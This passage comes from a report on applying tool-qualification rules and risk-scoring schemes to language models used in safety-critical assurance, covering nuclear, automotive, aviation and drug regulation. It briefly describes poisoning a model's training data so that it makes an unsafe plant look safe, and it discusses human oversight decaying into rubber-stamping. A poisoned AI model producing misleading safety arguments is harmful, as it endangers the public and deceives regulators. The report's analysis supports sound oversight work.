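The accuracy figures will go out of date first. Guerra and Khlaaf cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude scored below 50% on short factual questions, and a study in which small changes of wording cut accuracy on medical questions by up to 38%. They compare low scores like these with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. The comparison was loose even for those models, because answering trivia questions correctly is different from keeping a cooling system running reliably. Such scores are also little help to a buyer assessing a tool that retrieves approved documents. The models have improved since, and Alexander calls ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022, a "pale shadow" of version 5.5, which was current when he wrote.

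Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that newer models fabricate more, and that OpenAI has conceded that nobody can eliminate fabrication from language models. The first point relies on press reports from 2025. Fabrication may well be permanent, but people will always make mistakes too, so what matters is how often models and people make them and whether a reviewer can see them. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* cautions that it is hard to know in advance which flaws will last, and a sceptic who rests the case on error rates is assuming that this one will.

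Graydon and Lehman's claim that models reproduce patterns without grasping principles describes some limits of current models and some that would remain in better ones. They expect models to struggle with unusual cases and to repeat the faults in their training data. In the full report they add that generating text that resembles old arguments won't produce defeaters that reflect new knowledge of how arguments go wrong. A model that searches recent accident reports could avoid some of these problems. No improvement would let it find a fact that nobody has written down, such as a habit of the drivers or a valve that the operators have learned to open by hand. Engineers learn such things by visiting the plant and asking.

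The claim about understanding would still hold after almost any improvement in the models. Even if a model never missed a hazard, the operators on a night shift would need to recognise a combination of faults that the safety case covers on page 400, and the engineers who modify the plant in 20 years would need to know why a barrier is there. A perfect document wouldn't give them that knowledge. But a model that good could probably teach them, and Bloomfield lists promoting understanding among the roles AI might have. The sceptics' point then becomes a requirement that, if engineers used to learn the system by drafting and no longer draft, the organisation must say how they will learn it.

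Human oversight may get harder as models improve, since a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 drafts has little reason to read the next one closely. Better models would not remove Guerra and Khlaaf's security concerns either. An attacker who poisoned a model's training data could cause it to produce documents that make an unsafe plant look safe, and a more capable model would produce more convincing ones. Licensing tools also need access to sensitive nuclear data, and Guerra and Khlaaf see that access as a new way for weapons knowledge to spread.

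The burden of proof may shift. Bloomfield told his audience that engineers must justify using AI for now, but will in future have to justify not using it. British nuclear law could bring this about, because it already requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. According to slides from a meeting of the Software Certification Consortium (2025), models allow inexpensive analysis of informal arguments, which are often long and full of errors. If trials showed that a model regularly finds real defeaters in finished safety cases in an afternoon, an operator would need a reason to skip the search. The shift could come quite soon for use B, where the search adds a check and removes none, provided the operator keeps doing the hazard analysis properly. For use C, it would require evidence that nobody has started to collect about what engineers know after a year of approving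 lists they didn't write.

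## The case for applying existing tool-qualification rules

The sceptics want evidence before anyone relies on generative AI. Engineers who assess software tools tend to reply that safety standards specified that evidence years ago. Compilers, simulators and spreadsheets can also introduce errors into a safety argument. Instead of banning them, the standards require tool qualification, meaning the evidence an organisation must have before it relies on a tool's output without checking it. LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises clients to "treat the AI workflow as a tool". *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications*, a guide from the German company Validas, names ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 as existing standards that a developer can apply to AI tools. Both firms sell help with this, so it is worth checking how well the method works for uses A, B and C.

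### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

The car industry's standard (ISO, 2018) has the most explicit method, set out in a separate clause titled "Confidence in the use of software tools". Engineers consider one use of one tool and ask two questions about it.

Engineers first assess tool impact, which is whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or fail to detect one already there. They may choose TI1 only if they can argue that there is no such possibility. Every other case is TI2. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, which draws on the company's work selling chip-design software, notes that many uses of such software are classified as TI2.

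They then judge tool error detection, which is how confident they are that something in the process would prevent or catch the malfunction. High confidence is TD1 and medium confidence is TD2. Everything else, including not knowing, is TD3. The two answers together give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence that the process prevents or catches it | Level | Qualification |
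|---|---|---|---|
| No (TI1) | Any | TCL1 | Not required |
| Yes (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL1 | Not required |
| Yes (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL2 | Required |
| Yes (TI2) | Low or unknown (TD3) | TCL3 | Required |

Suppose a spreadsheet adds up the failure rates of a brake's parts. A wrong formula could make the brake look more reliable than it is, so the impact is TI2. If a second engineer recalculates the total with other software, detection is high and the spreadsheet is TCL1. If nobody does, the same spreadsheet is TCL3 and the company has to qualify it. Because the level depends on how a tool is used within a particular process, Siemens objects to vendors who advertise that a tool has "achieved" a confidence level. A buyer whose process lacks the vendor's checks can't rely on the vendor's result.

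The names are also confusing. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* describes TCL1 as the highest confidence level, which sounds like praise for the tool. The company's longer guide explains more clearly that TCL1 means "don't trust the tool". The organisation can skip qualification because it checks the tool's output. When checking is slow, TCL1 can take more work than qualifying the tool.

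At TCL2 and TCL3 the standard offers four ways to qualify a tool:

- Show a record of successful use for the same purpose.
- Assess how the vendor developed the tool.
- Validate the tool, which means testing it against the requirements for its intended use.
- Choose a tool whose vendor developed it to a safety standard.

The recommended method depends on the confidence level and the hazard class, from A to D, of the system under development. Siemens validates its own tools because a test examines the tool directly, while an audit can't guarantee that the vendor followed its process. It validates new versions as it releases them and warns buyers about certificates that claim to cover all future versions. That warning also matters for buyers of language models, because the company hosting a model may replace it several times during one car's development.

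### Aviation and general industry

DO-178C is the standard for aircraft software, and its companion, DO-330, covers tools. A team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to drop, reduce or automate a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the output as the standard prescribes. For example, a model that drafts test cases needs no qualification if engineers review each test as they would review a colleague's.

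DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool does and on how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be. Software is level A if its failure could be catastrophic and level D if its failure would be minor, the reverse of the order in ISO 26262.

- A code generator, or any other tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, could insert an error. It needs TQL-1 for level A software, TQL-2 for B, TQL-3 for C and TQL-4 for D.
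- Some tools automate one check, and the team then uses the result to justify dropping a different step as well. They need TQL-4 for levels A and B, and TQL-5 for C and D.
- A tool that could only fail to detect an error, in a check that nobody uses to justify further cuts, needs TQL-5.

Under this rule, a model used to search for defeaters in addition to the usual reviews (use B) needs no qualification unless the team cancels one of those reviews because of the search. The rule applies here only by analogy, because DO-178C covers software, and engineers analyse the hazards of a whole aircraft under separate guidance.

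IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* explains that the car industry adapted its own standard from it. IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes by what they produce. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code. T2 tools, such as test harnesses, can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce something that ends up in the code. A chatbot that drafts a hazard list looks like a text editor, which would put it in T1, the least demanding class. Someone could also argue for T3, because a missing hazard leads to a missing requirement and then to missing code. The classes suit tools that handle code, but they don't clearly cover a tool that generates the ideas behind it.

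### Uses A, B and C

ISO 26262 covers only road vehicles, but its two questions make sense for any system.

In use A, the model could copy a number wrongly or put a safety limit in the column for the operating range, so the impact is TI2. An engineer who compares every value with the approved original will very probably notice such an error, which gives TD1 and TCL1. If the engineer checks only one page in ten, the organisation cannot claim high confidence of catching errors and would have to qualify the tool.

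In use B, the model could miss a defeater, which counts as failing to detect an error, so the impact is again TI2. If reviewers still do their own full search, the safety case gets at least as much scrutiny as it would without the model, and TD1 is defensible. That rating is a little generous, because human reviewers also miss defeaters, as they did with the Nimrod, but nothing in the safety case then relies on the model having found everything. If a manager shortens the human search, detection falls to TD3 and the use becomes TCL3.

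Use C is different because one of its two main errors is much easier to detect than the other. If the draft includes a hazard involving a sensor the car doesn't have, the engineers will strike it out. If the draft omits the case where neither the driver nor the car is steering, the later checks are unlikely to catch the omission because they all start from the list. The omission is therefore TD3, and a cautious organisation classifies a use by its worst error, so use C is TCL3. Having another analyst search for hazards without seeing the draft could improve detection and might justify TD1 or TD2, but the second search would take roughly the time the draft was supposed to save.

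The tool impact is TI2 in all three uses, so the classification depends almost entirely on the detection rating. Siemens calls that rating subjective. Engineers set it by arguing that a reviewer would notice an error, so a weak argument makes the classification unreliable.

### Proposals for AI tools

In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (2025), Oscar Slotosch, a co-founder of Validas, proposes applying these rules to a chain of AI tools. The tools would design a car's software architecture, write the code and the tests, and review the results. The developer would classify every AI tool and then check the output with conventional software, such as static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it, and coverage measurement, which records how much of the code the tests exercise. Only a few human interventions would remain. Slotosch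 describes the concept as "primarily theoretical" and says it lacks practical implementation experience.

The idea is sound for code, because a static analyser finds a division by zero whether a person or a model wrote the code. It doesn't carry over to hazard analysis. If nobody has listed the case where the lane-centring function suspends itself after a touch of the brake, the code contains no alert for it, and the tests can reach 100% coverage without revealing the omission.

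Seres (2025) gives the space industry more cautious advice. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres tells developers working under European space standards or DO-178C to treat a language model as an unqualified tool. Seres considers the alternative, qualifying the model under DO-330, "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres, whose company Astra Labs sells software of this kind, wants the project's assurance plan to cover the use of the model. The team should also label all AI output, so that it can't mix with human work unnoticed, and track whether a person has reviewed each item.

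In one of his examples, an engineer asks a model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets the expected temperature by calling the same function, so it can never fail. The results would show a pass, so a reviewer has to read the test itself to catch the problem. Labelling the test as AI output helps only if somebody does that.

The fullest worked classification is in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026), by two engineers at NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for cars. They classify a tool that reviews software requirements written by people, dividing it into eight processing phases. One phase relies mainly on a language model, two combine a language model with ordinary predictable software, and five use only predictable software. The possible failures they list are corrupted input, corrupted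 output, false alarms and missed errors. The tool can't edit the requirements, and they tune it to favor false alarms over missed errors.

They rate the tool TI2 and TD1 and expect it to be TCL1, so it would need no qualification. They forbid using it as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate, but the safety case may claim that people reviewed the requirements with the tool's help. They would introduce tools that write requirements only after the reviewing tools have proved reliable, and only inside fixed controls. That order makes sense, and it would put use B well ahead of use C.

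The TD1 rating is less convincing. It rests partly on workflow guardrails and on later activities that would catch what the tool misses. But Di Miscio and Saracino calculate that full manual review would mean comparing tens of millions of pairs of documents, which would take tens of thousands of engineering days. They also warn that missed errors can make reviewers complacent. If people can't review everything without the tool, they are unlikely to catch most of what it misses. The two engineers give no measured detection rate that would resolve this doubt.

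### What the rules assume

Qualification works best when a tool gives the same output for the same input and a specification defines the correct output. By default, a language model meets neither condition. Leif Driebold of BTC Embedded Systems points out that the same prompt can give a different result tomorrow, while safety standards expect reproducible evidence (talk outline in *AI in a Safety Workflow*, Safety Critical Systems Club seminar programme, 29 October 2026).

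Repeatability is the smaller problem. An organisation can freeze the version of a model it runs itself and, as LHP recommends, store each output with the prompt and the model's identity. People also give different answers on different days. Repeatable output can still be wrong, since a frozen model may omit the same hazard every time.

The missing specification is much harder to fix. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers analysing one system will construct five different fault trees, and regards this as legitimate disagreement. Without an agreed correct answer, all four qualification methods fail for use C. A clean record of use means little because a missed hazard stays unnoticed until an accident. A buyer can rarely inspect how an AI company trained a general-purpose model, and the company is unlikely to have followed a safety standard when developing it. A team could try to validate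 the model by running it on older systems and counting how many of the known hazards it finds. The score would be informative, but it would not put a limit on what the model will miss in a new design.

The method also has no category for a list that is plausible but incomplete. A draft with five true hazards and one missing contains nothing that looks like a malfunction. An engineer who considers only false entries will classify use C as TCL1 and accept it. An engineer who considers omissions will correctly classify it as TCL3, but will then find no way to qualify the tool. The rules can therefore justify use A and give good grounds for refusing use C in its simplest form, provided that whoever applies them already knows which errors to consider.

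A large volume of output also weakens the argument that reviewers will detect a tool's errors. Ben Fulford of the engineering consultancy BMT, in another talk on the Safety Critical Systems Club programme, recalls that the first language model he used on a HAZOP got about 80% of the study right. Its mistakes were easy to spot, and checking every line was sensible. His later tool generates thousands of lines in minutes. He considers them accurate, but says nobody can properly review them all and that asking people to do so turns oversight into "theatre". An organisation that classified the earlier tool as TCL1 because people reviewed every line would have to redo the classification for the later one, even though its output is better.

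Siddique objects to the whole approach. Tool qualification deals with whether a tool works correctly, but he worries about how reading its output affects the engineer's own search, so he wants companies to qualify workflows instead. Defenders of the existing rules can partly answer this objection, because the detection rating already concerns the process around the tool. An organisation can lower that rating because reviewers will search less, although the definitions include no reminder to do so.

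### The standards in revision

Standards bodies are working on rules for AI tools. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the scope includes using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". Hazard analysis fits that wording loosely, since it takes place before anyone has decided which safety functions the system needs.

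Annex C of TS 22440 covers how to classify and qualify AI tools. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the document as a draft in June 2026. According to ISO/IEC, comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Siddique has already criticised the annex for addressing the tool without modelling how its output affects human reasoning. Hugues Bonnin of the car supplier AUMOVIO, who leads related work on AI-based tools in an ISO group, described the subject as "ongoing work" for the October seminar and promised to discuss its blind spots.

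The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026, and the draft still covers confidence in software tools. UL, a safety certification company, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the edition would be published in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, car makers have to apply the 2018 rules to language models, which ISO did not have in mind when it wrote them. Some researchers have begun to classify the uses of language models directly. *Culture Clashes* sorts them by how autonomously the model acts, how much its output matters, and how easily people can inspect the result.

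## The case for scoring each use separately

The qualification rules don't handle omissions well. Some engineering researchers and the US drug regulator rate each use of a tool rather than the tool itself. A company that does this can begin with the safest uses without first deciding whether AI belongs in assurance work at all.

Four such schemes are relevant to uses A, B and C. Their criteria differ, so the same use can get a different result from each.

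### Autonomy and impact

The simplest is the LLM Risk Assessment Framework, which Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, designed to give engineering companies a quick but systematic assessment. A rater makes two judgements about a use. One is how independently the model acts, on four levels inspired by the car industry's levels of driving automation:

- Level 0, assisted: the model improves what the user gives it and stays within that material.
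- Level 1, guided: the model contributes ideas of its own, and a person must approve each one before anything happens.
- Level 2, supervised: the model carries out a whole task, such as writing a set of requirements, while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary.
- Level 3, fully automated: people use the output without checking it.

The other judgement is how much harm a wrong output could do. Impact is low if the consequences are minimal or reversible. It is medium if a mistake can spread into later steps and affect cost, performance, safety or quality. It is high if the model directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or handles sensitive data or data that matters for compliance.

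A grid with autonomy on one side and impact on the other turns the two judgements into one of four risk levels, which rise as autonomy and impact rise. Each level has its own requirements:

| Risk | Typical uses | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Looking up documents, help with documentation | Follow normal quality management, with a person checking that the output is plausible |
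| Low | Summaries, consistency checks on requirements, design review assistants | Monitor continuously and, ideally, have the tool explain its output |
| Medium | Generating requirements, design proposals or test cases | Validate the use before deployment, and have a person confirm that each output is correct and traceable |
| High | Output that directly affects configurations, control logic or verification results | Validate comprehensively, provide a fallback, keep people able to intervene at all times, and follow an assurance process like the one for a safety case |

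Under the last row, an engineer who used a high-risk tool to save time on a safety case would have to write something like a second safety case about the tool.

Otten and colleagues rate two example uses. In the first, a model checks whether requirements are clear, complete and consistent, and suggests better wording. The user approves every change, so autonomy is level 1. A bad change could affect later design decisions, so impact is medium, and the risk is low on the grid. In the second, people with little legal training describe a situation and a model decides whether a particular law applies. Autonomy is level 3 and impact is high, so the risk is high.

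Otten and colleagues justify the low rating for the requirements checker on the grounds that the user's control means potential deviations are "detected immediately". This is true of a bad rewording, which the user sees and can reject, but not of a vague requirement that the checker passes over, because the user gets no suggestion to reject. They treat autonomy as the counterpart of controllability in ISO 26262, but being allowed to correct an error helps the user little if they can't see it.

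Otten and colleagues' legal example points to a better reading. They count that system as fully automated because its users lack the expertise to verify the model's answer. Similarly, an engineer reading a draft hazard list can judge every entry, but not whether the list is complete. By the same reasoning, use C is level 3 on completeness, regardless of what is written on the approval form about human control.

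The grid also leaves out how often people use the tool. Otten and colleagues mention frequency of use as the counterpart of exposure in the car standard, but only autonomy and impact affect the rating. Reformatting 500 chapters gets the same rating as reformatting one, although it gives an error far more chances to get through. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs validation and refinement, and that it can't yet measure how mature a given application is.

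### Whether people can see the error

*Culture Clashes*, which Thomas and Wagner presented at a car engineering congress in Detroit in April 2026, keeps autonomy and impact and adds a third property, the observability of the artefact. The artefact is whatever the model produces, such as code, a test or a table of hazards. In assurance work, the useful way to judge observability is to ask whether a person examining the artefact could tell if it were wrong.

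How easily an error can be noticed depends on its kind, so a rater has to consider each kind separately. In use C, the engineer can easily see false entries but can't see missing ones. A hazard rated too low is in between, because the engineer has to redo the rating to notice the error. A rater who considers only the document could score use C as highly observable, since the document is a page of plain English that anyone can read.

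Scoring observability also helps identify simple improvements. Suppose the model in use A must print the page number of the approved original beside every value it copies. Its autonomy and impact stay the same, but a reviewer can now check each value in seconds. No similar change would reveal the missing entries in use C, although a list of the functions the model analyzed would at least show which ones it skipped.

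Thomas and Wagner also examine the psychology of trust and count unwarranted rejection of the tools as a risk alongside over-reliance. A team that abandons a defeater search after the tool raises two silly objections may miss a good third one. These attitudes also affect the ratings, because someone who distrusts language models will imagine worse errors than an enthusiast rating the same use.

### Causes, barriers and benefits

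Safety engineers have long used bow-tie diagrams to analyse accidents. The unwanted event sits in the middle, with lines connecting it to possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. Barriers on each line show what could stop a cause from leading to the event, or the event from leading to harm. Simon Diemert, of the safety engineering company Critical Systems Labs, adapted the method to language models with Viger and others in *Balancing the Risks and Benefits of Using Large Language Models to Support Assurance Case Development* (2025). According to Yu and colleagues, the paper identifies four common uses in the literature, adds seven new ones, and presents a method for weighing each use's risks against its benefits.

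A bow-tie for use C, applied to the lane-centring function, might contain the following:

- Event: the team accepts a hazard list that omits the situation in which nobody is steering.
- Causes: the description given to the model doesn't mention that a touch of the brake suspends steering; the model repeats hazards that are common in published analyses; the engineer reads five good entries and stops looking.
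- Barriers before the event: someone checks the description against the design; the engineer writes a list before opening the draft; a second analyst applies a different method.
- Consequences: the requirements include no alert, no test covers the situation, and a driver eventually looks away while the car drifts.
- Barriers after the event: someone searches the finished safety case for defeaters; ordinary drivers try the function before it goes on sale.
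- Benefits: the engineer saves drafting time, and the model may suggest a hazard that the engineer would have missed.

The causes include the engineer's behaviour as well as the model's, so a rater who considers only the software will miss those that come from the engineer. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025), a Fraunhofer conference paper, applies STPA to the use of language models. STPA suits this job because an analyst can treat the engineer and the model as two controllers.

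Neither the engineer's approval of the draft nor the assessor's tracing of each hazard to its tests guards against a hazard missing from the list, because both people start from that list. Including these checks as barriers would make the diagram overstate the protection against omissions. It helps to write beside each barrier what the person starts from.

Viger has applied this kind of analysis to two uses. The first is defeater search, where invented objections mostly cause false doubt. The second is change impact assessment, in which a model finds the parts of a safety case that a design change affects. A safety case can contain thousands of connected parts, and a small change to the system may affect distant ones. An engineer wastes a few minutes if the model flags an irrelevant part, but an outdated claim stays in the accepted argument if the model overlooks an important one. In both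 uses, a model reads a finished safety case and lists things for engineers to look at, but a typical error is much worse in the second. Viger reports early results in which models do well on tightly constrained changes, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another, and is still evaluating wider ones.

The bow-tie is the only one of the four schemes with a place for benefits, and this changes the assessment of use B. In a trial with eight practitioners, Viger found that about 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from people. A scheme that records only risks would give no weight to the model's extra defeaters, although they improve safety.

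The method has its own drawbacks. It gives no overall score, so a manager can't use it to rank 40 proposals, and drawing 40 diagrams would take a long time. Whoever draws the diagram can also forget a cause, which would leave the analysis of omissions incomplete.

### How much the decision depends on the model

Drug companies use AI to produce information about whether a drug is safe and effective, for example by predicting how patients will fare. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on such uses, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. This scheme has the most regulatory experience behind it, because the agency had handled more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016.

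The guidance has seven steps. A company first writes down the question it wants to answer, then the context of use, which FDA defines as how the company uses the model to address that question. The context of use is close to what this report means by a use case. The company next rates the model risk. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) summarises its two parts as model influence, meaning how much the model's evidence contributes relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, meaning how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model's output is credible for that use.

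Suppose a model predicts which patients in a drug trial can safely go home after a dose without overnight monitoring. The prediction has high influence if the decision rests on it alone, and less if a doctor also examines every patient. The consequence of sending the wrong patient home is the same either way. A company can therefore lower its model risk by gathering other evidence, without improving the model.

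Writing down the question is useful in assurance work too. For use A it could be "Does the application state the approved analysis correctly?" and for use B "Are there objections that the authors and reviewers haven't answered?" For use C it would have to be "What are all the ways this function could endanger someone?" An organisation can confirm its answer to the first question but not the last, and a team that has to write the question on a form may notice this before buying the tool.

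The US government still listed the FDA guidance as a draft in July 2026, but Davies (2026) writes in *The FDA* that the agency will expect companies to apply the framework. The framework's main ideas, including a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, reappear in *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, a set of ten principles that the agency published with the European Medicines Agency in January 2026. The draft deals with models that produce information about drugs, so it applies to drafting safety arguments only by analogy.

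### The three uses compared

The ratings below apply each scheme's definitions to the three example uses. The schemes' developers did not make them. The ratings are based on the assumptions that a person compares every value with the original in use A, that the reviewers still do their own full search in use B, and that an engineer corrects the draft in use C but nobody searches for hazards separately.

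| Scheme | Use A: new layout for an approved analysis | Use B: defeaters in a finished safety case | Use C: first hazard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and impact | Level 2, high impact: medium risk | Level 1, medium impact: low risk | Level 2, high impact: medium risk (or level 3: high risk) |
| Observability | High: comparison with the original shows errors | Mixed: false objections are visible, missed ones are not | Low: a missing hazard leaves no trace |
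| Bow-tie | Strong barrier: the comparison | Strong barrier: the reviewers' own search | No barrier against omissions until after the list is accepted |
| Influence and consequence | Low influence, high consequence: medium risk | Low influence, high consequence: medium risk | High influence, high consequence: high risk |

The schemes disagree most seriously about uses A and C. The autonomy and impact grid can put them at the same level, because in both the model produces a whole document that matters for safety. The other three schemes clearly separate them. The grid does not account for the approved original, which lets a reviewer of use A see what the model got wrong. A company that followed the grid would either require more validation than use A needs or, much worse, approve use C with the same precautions as use A. Rating use C as level 3 avoids this, but only if the rater thinks of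 doing so.

The schemes also disagree on whether use A is riskier than use B. The grid rates A higher because it treats producing a document as more autonomous than suggesting objections. The drug regulator's scheme rates them equally because in both cases people have already done the main work and the model adds little to it. That seems the better reasoning, although the human work in use B is easier to cut back unnoticed. Nobody would submit a licence application without the original analysis, but outsiders would find it hard to tell that a search for defeaters had been shortened.

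Use B does worse on observability than on the other schemes. A defeater that the model missed is as invisible as a missing hazard in use C, but nobody relies on the model's list of defeaters being complete. We need to know who relies on the output, and for what, to tell whether poor observability is a problem.

An engineer's corrections to the draft don't make the model's influence low in use C, though some readers may also dispute this rating. Influence is relative to other evidence, and corrections that start from the draft aren't separate evidence about what it lacks. A second hazard list, written by someone who hadn't seen the draft, would be separate evidence. It would lower the influence rating and add a strong barrier to the bow-tie, but leave the grid's ratings for autonomy and impact unchanged. The car industry's qualification rules lead to similar results, since they clear A and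 B under the same conditions and stop C.

### Levels, raters and benefits

Otten and colleagues look up the risk level in a grid and don't do arithmetic with it. A company with 40 proposed uses will be tempted to calculate with risk levels, because numbers are easy to sort and to compare with a threshold. Many engineers are also used to this kind of arithmetic from FMEA, where teams have traditionally multiplied scores for severity, frequency and detection.

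Multiplying levels gives unreliable results. Suppose a company scores impact as 1, 2 or 3 and multiplies it by the autonomy level, from 0 to 3. Any use at level 0 then scores zero, even if a mistake could kill someone. Use B, at level 1 with medium impact, scores 2, while a fully automated, low-impact tool that files meeting notes scores 3 and looks riskier. If the company numbers the autonomy levels from 1 to 4 instead, both score 4, though neither tool has changed. The levels are in order, but the steps between them have no fixed size, so the product has no meaning.

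A grid avoids the arithmetic, though somebody still has to decide which combinations count as equally risky. It also hides the reasons for a rating. Use A is rated "medium" mostly because a copying error could matter, while use C gets the same rating because nobody will notice what is missing. A manager who sees only the ratings can't tell which precaution each use needs, so the register of approved uses should also record the worst error for each use and the check meant to catch it.

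Raters will disagree even when they agree on the facts. For use C, one could choose level 1 because the engineer approves every entry, another level 2 because the model writes the whole list, and a third level 3 because nobody can verify that the list is complete. The definitions support each choice. The impact of use A could be medium, because an error would spread through later steps, or high, because a licence application contains compliance data. Averaging the ratings would hide these disagreements. It is more useful for two people to rate a use separately, each writing down the error and the check they had in mind, and then compare what they wrote. Often they were rating different uses, because one assumed a full comparison with the original and the other a quick read. At least one of them should come from outside the team that wants the tool, since that team would save time and so has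 a reason to choose level 1.

The lack of a benefit score distorts decisions in both directions. A low rating can look like an approval, so a company may adopt many safe tools that save no time but still need monitoring. A medium rating can look like a warning, even though one medium-rated use, such as use A, might save weeks and another only an afternoon. In use B the benefit is itself a matter of safety, so refusing the tool carries a risk that none of the scoring schemes includes. Adding benefit as another number to multiply would make things worse, because a large enough saving could then outweigh any danger. It is better to decide first which errors are unacceptable, then consider savings only for the uses that pass.

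### From assisting to deciding

All four schemes rate a use as someone describes it on a given day, but people's habits change afterwards. Suppose a company approves use B on the condition that reviewers search the safety case themselves before they open the model's list. After a few months, the reviewers open the list first to save time. A year later, a manager notices that the model usually finds what the reviewers find and cuts the review from two days to half a day. The tool, prompt and approval form haven't changed, but the reviewers now take a lack of objections from the model as a sign that there are none, so the model has gone from assisting to deciding.

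The original ratings no longer hold, though no decision along the way needed to look risky at the time. The use has moved from level 1 towards level 3 on the autonomy scale, since nobody checks for anything missing from the model's output. Its influence has gone from low to high, and the bow-tie has lost its strong barrier. Viger presents both of his uses as safe because they support existing methods without replacing them, and this use no longer meets that condition.

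A drug manufacturer's case shows where such reliance can lead. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* reports that when inspectors found gaps in the company's process validation, its representatives allegedly said they hadn't known the requirements because the AI hadn't flagged them. The company was relying on a drafting tool to know what the law required. It is unclear whether it drifted into this or worked that way from the start, but rating the tool as a drafting aid would have missed the danger either way.

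According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the FDA's letter requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. The article notes that the FDA hasn't said how much review is enough, and raises the possibility that review could shrink as the tool's proven reliability grows. It expects that, without a clear rule, quality staff will keep reviewing heavily because they may be held responsible for violations.

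Neither rule would stop drift in a safety case. If every output needs a signature, reviewers can keep signing while reading less. Reducing review as the tool proves reliable is reasonable for use A, where a company can count the copying errors in past conversions and then check fewer pages. It doesn't work for use C, where a clean record is little evidence of reliability.

An approval can specify the human step that must stay in place, such as the reviewers' own search, and lapse if anyone shortens it. The company can also rate the use again when the supplier replaces the model, when the volume of work grows sharply, or when people start using the output for a decision that the approval doesn't mention. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, lists performance drift among the problems the FDA's draft tries to address, so regulators are familiar with the need to recheck the model. Changes in how people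 work with the model are harder to see. One easy check in use B is to count the defeaters that reviewers find and the model misses. If the count falls to zero, the model may have become very good, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. A manager who wants to cut the review should have to find out which before the approval changes.

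## The case for judging the way of working rather than the tool

Siddique argues that whether AI helps or harms a safety analysis depends largely on the order of the work, such as whether reviewers search for issues themselves before opening the model's list. His March 2026 paper describes four ways for people and an AI to divide up an analysis and gives a formula for each. With the same AI and equally able engineers, one arrangement finds 68% of a system's safety issues and another finds 90%. Because of this gap, he wants organisations to qualify workflows instead of tools.

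The formulas measure the share of a system's safety issues that end up in the final analysis, so they capture only omissions. A false entry doesn't lower the score, and a hazard that the team finds but rates too low counts as found. Every issue also has equal weight, so an analysis can score 85% even if the 15% it misses includes a fatal hazard. Omissions are still a sensible place to start, because they are the errors that the qualification rules handle worst.

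### How a draft narrows the search

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI-generated analysis narrows the reasoning of the engineer who reads it, and attributes this narrowing to four mechanisms.

Scope framing comes from the categories in the draft. For a robot that helps elderly people at home, an AI trained on general robotics texts might list mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who reads that list can easily think of another kind of collision, but will find it harder to think of a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warnings. Siddique supposes that framing leaves 80% of the issues within the engineer's reach. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which used a language model to propose accident scenarios for an STPA, warns that this can skew which scenarios people consider. It asks readers to treat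 the results as candidates, not as a complete list.

A reviewer also has to divide time between checking the draft's entries and looking for what is missing. Checking has an end and produces visible progress, while an hour spent looking for missing hazards may turn up nothing. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70% of the effort, and his calculation uses 70%, which leaves 30% for the search.

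Engineers then drop some of the hazards they find in the search because they doubt themselves. If the AI has listed the same hazard, the engineer takes the agreement as confirmation. If it hasn't, the engineer has to trust their own judgement over a system that has processed far more safety analyses than any person, and may drop the finding. In the model, engineers are assumed to keep 70% of such findings.

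The last mechanism is shorter schedules. Managers who see an AI finish a draft in minutes may cut the time allowed for an analysis from 40 hours to 24. Nothing in the finished document shows how the cut weakened the analysis, so they have no reason to avoid further cuts.

Siddique multiplies the four figures because each mechanism acts on what the others have left. The first three leave the reviewer with 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17%, of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. Cutting the time to 60% reduces this to 10%. An engineer who working alone would find 85% of the issues therefore finds about 9% of the issues missing from the draft.

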